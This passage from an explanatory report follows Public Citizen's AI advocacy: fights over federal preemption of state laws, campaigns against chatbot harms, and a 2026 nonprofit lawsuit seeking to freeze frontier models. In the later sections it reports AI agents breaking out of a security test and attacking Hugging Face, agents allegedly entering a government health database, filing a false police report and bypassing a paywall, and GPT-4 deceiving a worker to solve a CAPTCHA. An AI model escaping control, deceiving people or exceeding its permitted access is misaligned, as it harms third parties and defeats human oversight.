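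Blackburn abandoned the compromise almost at once, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted for removal once the deal had collapsed. Many others had opposed the moratorium alongside Public Citizen, including 40 state attorneys general and 260 state legislators. Blackburn's change of mind probably mattered more than any advocacy group's campaign.

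### Were the group's warnings accurate?

During the Senate debate, Public Citizen published a preliminary spreadsheet of roughly 200 state measures that it said the moratorium threatened. An accompanying release, *List of State AI and Tech Protections Impacted by Cruz Moratorium*, described laws in Kentucky, Utah, Tennessee and North Dakota as "blocked", "invalidated", "voided" and "preempted". North Dakota's law, for example, stops insurers from letting AI alone decide whether to approve care.

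Public Citizen was right that the moratorium was broad. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, tested a sample of state laws against the House and Senate texts and concluded that each text could reach even laws on social media algorithms and data privacy. But Public Citizen's release was about the Senate version, and its verbs fit the House version better. Under Cruz's text, a state could keep enforcing its laws if it gave up the money, as Branch acknowledged in *Stop AI Preemption Fact Sheet*. Public Citizen also warned in the release that bans on deepfake pornography would be "all gone", but many of those bans are criminal laws, which the House text exempted.

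The group put the money at stake at $42.5 billion, roughly the size of the entire federal broadband program, known as BEAD, which Congress funded in 2021. Cruz replied that the condition applied only to states that accepted part of a new $500 million. Critics thought the wording could also let the government take back earlier grants, and the Senate's parliamentarian, who rules on what a budget bill may contain, asked Cruz to make clear that it did not. The $42.5 billion was therefore a worst case under ambiguous wording, and the group should have said so.

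### Preemption by executive action

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that agencies withhold AI-related funding from states with "burdensome" AI rules, but the plan was not binding. In September, Cruz said the moratorium was "not at all dead", according to Built In. That autumn, House Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill but dropped the idea in early December.

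Trump then acted on his own, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11. The order created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for broadband money left over after paying to build networks, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports. A president cannot cancel state laws by executive order, so the laws stayed in force.

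The order also directed David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, to help draft a federal law to replace the state rules. Public Citizen has criticized Sacks's conflicts of interest. He sold some holdings but kept stakes in technology companies under White House ethics waivers. The public waivers show that he had an interest in the outcome, but not that this interest determined the policy, which Cruz and others had wanted before the order.

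In a legislative framework published on March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override state laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever they conflicted. According to Broadband Breakfast, EPIC responded that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

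By then, Colorado had weakened its AI law without a court ruling. The 2024 act required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions, such as whom to hire. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over it, and on May 14 Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers. The suits may have contributed, but Polis had his own reasons to want a lighter law and had supported the moratorium a year earlier. Other states were "increasingly" regulating AI six months after the order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

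### A federal floor or a single national rule?

In May 2025, Branch set out the group's case for a floor in *Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Is Dangerous and Reckless*, a Public Citizen statement to a House subcommittee. Branch argued that the public was living with the consequences of Congress's slow response to social media. Branch also argued that preempting state laws before writing a federal one would leave nothing in their place: "There is no bill. There is no timeline. There is no plan."

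In the statement, Branch cited several state laws as models. California's included rules on labeling AI content, disclosing training data and protecting children on social media. Branch also praised Colorado's original AI Act, Utah's rules on mental health chatbots and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, and credited New York with adopting an "AI Bill of Rights", though that was only a bill.

Supporters of a single national rule argue that a company serving the whole country has to comply with every state's law, and that a startup can less easily afford the lawyers than Google can. Branch replied that AI companies were thriving under existing state laws and cited OpenAI's value of $300 billion and Anthropic's of $61.5 billion. This is weak evidence, because many of the laws were new, Colorado's had not taken effect, and the value of the largest companies reveals little about the costs of small ones.

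A second argument concerns interstate commerce. An AI model works the same way everywhere, so a company may apply the strictest large state's rules to all its customers, and Californians would in effect make policy for Texans. Congress can prevent this, but the Constitution does not require it to. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers raise pigs for pork sold in the state, although almost all of those farmers are elsewhere.

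The third argument is that state rules will slow American companies in their competition with China. Branch called the rivalry "manufactured" and said there was no evidence that consumer protection and competitiveness were incompatible. That is too dismissive, because a rule that delayed new models could matter in a close race. But most of the laws on Branch's list, such as North Dakota's insurance rule, would not delay new models. The case for one national rule is strongest for laws on how companies develop and test their most advanced models, where fifty sets of requirements would duplicate a lot of work. It is much weaker for laws on how insurers, employers or campaigns use AI.

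A floor would not remove the patchwork, but it would let a state respond to a new harm without waiting for Congress.

### Lobbyists and voters

Public Citizen attributes the push for preemption to industry influence. In 2024 its researcher Mike Tanglis counted more than 3,400 people who had lobbied the federal government on AI the year before, over twice as many as in 2022. The count, which comes from the disclosure reports that lobbyists must file, does not show how much time they spent on AI or which side they took, so it includes opponents of preemption.

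To show that voters disagree with the industry, Public Citizen compiled about two dozen polls by other organizations in an April 2026 memo, *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI*. The group asserts that voters "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment", but the polls it cites show a milder view, that most people want AI developed slowly and under rules. The memo also refers to polling over the past decade, but the oldest poll it lists dates from December 2021.

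The evidence of public support for regulating AI in general is good because it includes independent polls. Pew found that 64 percent of Democrats and 55 percent of Republicans worried that the government would regulate AI too little. The evidence on preemption is thinner, since only two polls in the memo address it directly and advocacy groups sponsored both. In one, 57 percent opposed and 19 percent supported using the defense bill to block state AI laws. Some of those opposed may have objected to using the defense bill for this purpose, and a national standard with real protections might have polled better.

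### The FRONTIER Act and the new Congress

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft law that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The proposed preemption was still far narrower and shorter than the 2025 moratorium.

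The two sponsors' FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers to disclose risks, hire outside auditors or report incidents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, covers disclosure and incident reports. States would keep their general laws, their protections for minors and their rules for businesses that use AI, so most of the laws Branch defended in 2025 would survive. Branch's complaint that Congress had no plan no longer applies.

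After the midterm elections gave Democrats control of the House from January, Trahan moved closer to Public Citizen's position. Her explanation of the bill, dated November 19, calls for "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that are more protective than the federal one. Deciding which laws qualify can be difficult. A state might, for example, require reports on more kinds of incident than the federal law does but give companies longer to file them.

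H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A Democratic House can refuse to pass a bill that limits how strictly states regulate AI, but Trump can veto one that sets minimum federal standards and lets states go further. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, expects the threat of a veto to push Congress toward light regulation. If the two sides cannot agree, states will keep their power to regulate AI, and the Justice Department's task force can keep challenging their laws in court.

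## Which AI harms does Public Citizen campaign against, and why did it sue to halt frontier models?

Most of Public Citizen's AI campaigns concern harms that people already suffer or soon could, such as deception, emotional manipulation and higher electricity bills. The group paid much less attention to the risk that humans could lose control of AI until the summer of 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a security test. In November it joined three other nonprofits in asking a California court to stop five companies from developing more capable models. It had first called for a pause in April 2023, for different reasons.

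### The 2023 report and the call for a pause

*Sorry in Advance!* (Claypool and Hunt, 2023), a Public Citizen report, sorts the harms of generative AI into five groups: damage to democracy, consumers, equality, workers and the environment. The title comes from Snapchat's introduction of its chatbot, My AI, when the company warned users that it "can be tricked into saying just about anything" and apologized in advance. Weissman commented on the report but did not write it.

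Claypool and Hunt mostly collected other people's findings. They cited a test in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate got Google's chatbot, Bard, to produce false and potentially harmful material in 78 of 100 cases. On jobs, they cited forecasts from the industry's optimists, including a McKinsey study suggesting that machines would do about half of all work within two decades, and argued that even these forecasts implied enormous disruption. The plaintiffs in the 2026 suit use the same method. Its weakness is that people who exaggerate what AI can do will also exaggerate how much it can disrupt.

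Claypool and Hunt wanted a pause until the government had adopted meaningful safeguards. A month earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, had published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Claypool and Hunt objected mainly to the rush to release and sell products. In an undated set of recommendations, Public Citizen went further, seeking an "extended pause on further development and deployment". It also proposed a federal agency with at least 2,500 employees that could require companies to get a license before training a large language model. Congress created no such agency, and the companies kept releasing models.

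### Chatbots that act like people

The 2023 report also described the "Eliza effect", named after a chatbot that an MIT professor built in the 1960s. People who talked with the simple program came to feel that a mind was behind it. In September 2023, Claypool developed the point in a second Public Citizen report, *Chatbots Are Not People*.

Claypool argued that people respond socially to anything that talks like a person, even when they know it is a machine. Companies strengthen this response by giving a chatbot a name, a voice, a face or apparent feelings. Users then trust it more, tell it more about themselves and may come to depend on it. A company that earns money from subscriptions or advertising can exploit that attachment even if the chatbot says nothing false. Labeling a chatbot as AI may not be enough, so Claypool wanted limits on the human-like features themselves.

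Later research supports part of this argument. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. The heaviest users were lonelier and more dependent on it, though loneliness may cause heavy use as well as result from it. The researchers also assigned some people to a voice version, which is more human-like than text. At moderate levels of use, those people did slightly better than the people who typed, so how much someone uses a chatbot may matter more than how human it seems.

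The model bill that Public Citizen published in October 2025 applies Claypool's argument to children. A Florida mother, Megan Garcia, had already sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its characters. In May 2025 the judge declined, at that early stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. That ruling helps laws like the model bill, although a higher court could still disagree. A rule on design is also easier to defend than the election deepfake laws that judges struck down, because it does not depend on what the chatbot says about politics.

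### Sora 2 and Grok

Public Citizen has also asked for particular products to be withdrawn. In November 2025 it wrote to Altman demanding that OpenAI take down Sora 2, an app that makes realistic videos from written instructions. J.B. Branch, who spoke for the group, saw the app mainly as a threat to democracy because voters might stop believing any video. OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, but it had tightened its rules the month before, after complaints from Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate and the actors' union. Ordinary people whose faces appear in fake videos have no estate or union to complain for them, which supports the group's case for testing such products before release.

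OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing the app. Press reports cited the cost of computing power and a shift toward business customers. Public Citizen got the result it wanted, but no known evidence links the decision to its letter.

Public Citizen has also campaigned to keep Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, out of federal agencies. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". The next month, Public Citizen and more than thirty other groups asked the White House budget office to bar agencies from using it. They argued that Grok failed President Trump's own requirement that AI systems bought by the government be truthful and neutral. Four weeks later, the government's purchasing agency agreed to offer Grok to every federal agency for 42 cents per agency.

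The groups tried again in early 2026, after users prompted Grok to make sexual images of real women and children. xAI restricted the editing of photographs of real people, but regulators in several countries were also pressing it to do so. By then, the Defense Department had announced that it would bring Grok onto its networks. The letters asked officials to apply the administration's own standard, but the officials had no legal duty to answer.

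### Weapons, electricity bills and trade rules

In *A.I. Joe* (February 2024), Weissman and Savannah Wooten argued that autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, dehumanize the people they kill and make mass killing easier to tolerate. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each attack. Weissman and Wooten wanted the United States to renounce autonomous weapons and support a treaty against them. Their moral argument holds even if the weapons aim better than soldiers do, but it is weaker for defensive systems that shoot down missiles, where a human decision may come too late.

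In several smaller campaigns, Public Citizen complains that companies keep the profits from AI while other people bear the costs or risks. Households may pay for data centers' power lines through their electricity bills. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software needs a driver ready to take over, so a driver who takes the name literally endangers everyone else on the road. Weissman warned in 2023 that fake content could manipulate the stock market, which would hurt investors who had never used the AI software. Public Citizen also worries about the largest technology companies' stakes in AI startups, and it recommends barring dominant companies from buying them. It opposes "digital trade" terms that would stop governments from inspecting AI source code. Like preemption, such terms can take away a power to regulate before legislators have used it.

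### Has Weissman's view of catastrophic risk changed?

In his 2023 article for members, Weissman put nearer threats ahead of self-aware machines, but he also warned that AI could help people make bioweapons and nuclear weapons. He took the possibility of mass death seriously from the start, but he was more concerned about people using AI to cause it than about an AI system acting against people on its own.

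Weissman's 2024 letters gave that idea more attention. In June he cited the resignations of OpenAI's safety leaders, and in September he proposed that a board of experts decide when OpenAI had built AGI. That proposal makes sense only if AGI might be built. He did not say that catastrophic risks had become more important than present harms, and most of Public Citizen's work in 2025 was still about consumers, children and elections.

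The change is clearer in Public Citizen than in Weissman. In 2023, Claypool and Hunt set aside "more speculative threats", while the November 2026 complaint raises human extinction in its second paragraph. That complaint came from four groups and their lawyers, so it is not direct evidence of how Weissman ranks the risks. Even then, Public Citizen put bioweapons and cyberattacks in the headline of its announcement, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026). Weissman's 2023 article had already named bioweapons, though not cyberattacks.

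The evidence had also changed. The 2023 report's best example of a disobedient machine was a test in which GPT-4 told a hired worker that it had a vision impairment so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. Researchers had set up that test and helped the model, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to.

### Responses to the security incidents of 2026

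In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies warned in a letter of a "limited window" to prepare for widespread cyberattacks using AI. They asked for more government investment to protect hospitals, water systems and other critical infrastructure. In Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*, Branch replied that if the threat justified urgent government action, it also justified binding rules on the companies creating it, and accused them of spending millions on lobbyists to weaken such rules.

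Hospitals would need better defenses against AI attacks even if every American laboratory were well regulated, because attackers can use models from elsewhere, so the companies' request is not hypocritical in itself. Branch's criticism fairly applies to any signatory that asked for public money while opposing rules on its own systems, but the dozens of signatories did not all have the same record.

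OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September. Public Citizen responded with *Big Tech's Recklessness Warrants Civil and Criminal Investigation*. By the end of that month, the Federal Trade Commission had confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. The commission can bring civil cases but must leave criminal prosecution to the Justice Department.

### The suit against five AI developers

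On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit in San Francisco Superior Court. The other plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. The four groups' lead lawyer, Matthew Platkin, was New Jersey's attorney general until January. The defendants include the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that Weissman had spent almost two years trying to dissolve.

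Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI discovered only days later. It then describes other incidents in which, the plaintiffs allege, AI agents acted without human control. One agent gained access to an Australian government health database, another sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and a third got around a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia. These incidents differ greatly in seriousness and none comes close to a catastrophe, but together they support the narrower claim that the companies cannot reliably control their agents.

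To show the larger danger, the plaintiffs rely on statements by the companies and their leaders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Courts generally let plaintiffs use a company's own statements against it, but some of these are weak evidence. Musk, for example, compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, nine years before he founded xAI. Platkin LLP may have found the most useful statement in Anthropic's November filing to sell shares to the public, which warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies can be liable for misleading investors in such filings, but they also use them to list remote dangers.

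The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, the statute that Bonta used against OpenAI four days later. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly;
- developing AGI or superintelligence;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
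- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The law lets a court treat a violation of another law as unfair competition. The plaintiffs cite public nuisance as that violation. They say the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of their own computer systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026).

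The plaintiffs want a court order rather than money. Hetzscholdt's *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (2026) reports that the order would stop the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than their best ones on the day of the suit. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes a further ban on AI systems that carry out or direct research toward such systems on their own. The current versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could stay on sale under both bans.

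### Can the groups sue, and can a court order a halt?

California voters narrowed the Unfair Competition Law in 2004, so that a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to respond to the threats from the companies' models. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, in *California Medical Association v. Aetna*. A doctors' association could sue an insurer, the court held, because the association's staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to the insurer's policy, though time spent preparing the lawsuit does not count.

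The precedent gives Public Citizen a good chance on this point. The companies can reply that AI has been part of the group's ordinary work since 2023, and that it would have spent the money anyway. The group will need records showing which projects it gave up and why. It can more easily connect those costs to the attacks of 2026 than to a superintelligence that does not yet exist.

Future harm is harder for the plaintiffs to argue. The statute allows orders against someone who "proposes to engage" in unfair competition, so they can sue before a disaster happens. But judges usually want proof that a future nuisance is likely, and the 25 percent figure is a chief executive's guess. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies responsible for lead paint in old houses because they had promoted it while knowing it was dangerous. That case supports the argument based on the AI companies'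 own warnings, but it concerned paint that was already on the walls, and local governments had brought the suit.

Lawyers had expressed doubt about such cases in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* even before the nonprofits sued. Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of safety failures substantial but the requested order much harder to justify. He objects that the plaintiffs treat incomplete understanding of AI systems as an inability to control them. Nobody can fully predict a new drug's effects either, yet regulators approve drugs after testing. The comparison also helps the plaintiffs, though, because a drug company must prove its product safe before selling it, while an AI company generally doesn't have to.

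The companies will probably argue that legislators should decide whether to halt frontier models. California courts can decline an unfair competition case that would require them to set complex economic policy. The state's SB 53 also requires developers of frontier models to report serious incidents, which implies that they may keep developing them. The plaintiffs can answer that requiring companies to report incidents doesn't give them permission to cause them.

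The order would also be hard to enforce. A new model might write better software and give worse medical advice than the old one, and a judge would have to decide whether it was "more capable". Even a fix that made a model more reliable could violate the order. In 2023 Weissman argued that no company could slow down while its rivals kept going. The order would solve that problem among the five companies it covers, but it would not reach Chinese laboratories or American companies outside the suit.

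Other plaintiffs have asked for less. Florida wants a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Eight other states want to stop OpenAI from building self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. A judge could grant either request without freezing the technology at a particular date. A judge in the nonprofits' case could also accept the hacking claims, order stricter isolation of agents during tests, and refuse the rest.

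OpenAI has shown that a pause is possible. After Florida's request in September, a spokesperson said the company had stopped training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, Claims Journal reported. OpenAI could now argue that no order is necessary, and the plaintiffs could reply that it can resume at any time. The companies also face a legal risk if they slow down together. A separate lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI unit of illegally agreeing to do so, according to Bot Mutiny. A court order or a statute would spare them that risk, which favors public rules over leaving the pace to the companies.

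Meta declined to comment on the nonprofits' suit, and the other defendants did not immediately respond to reporters. As of November 13, no defendant had filed an answer in court and no judge had ruled on any part of the case.
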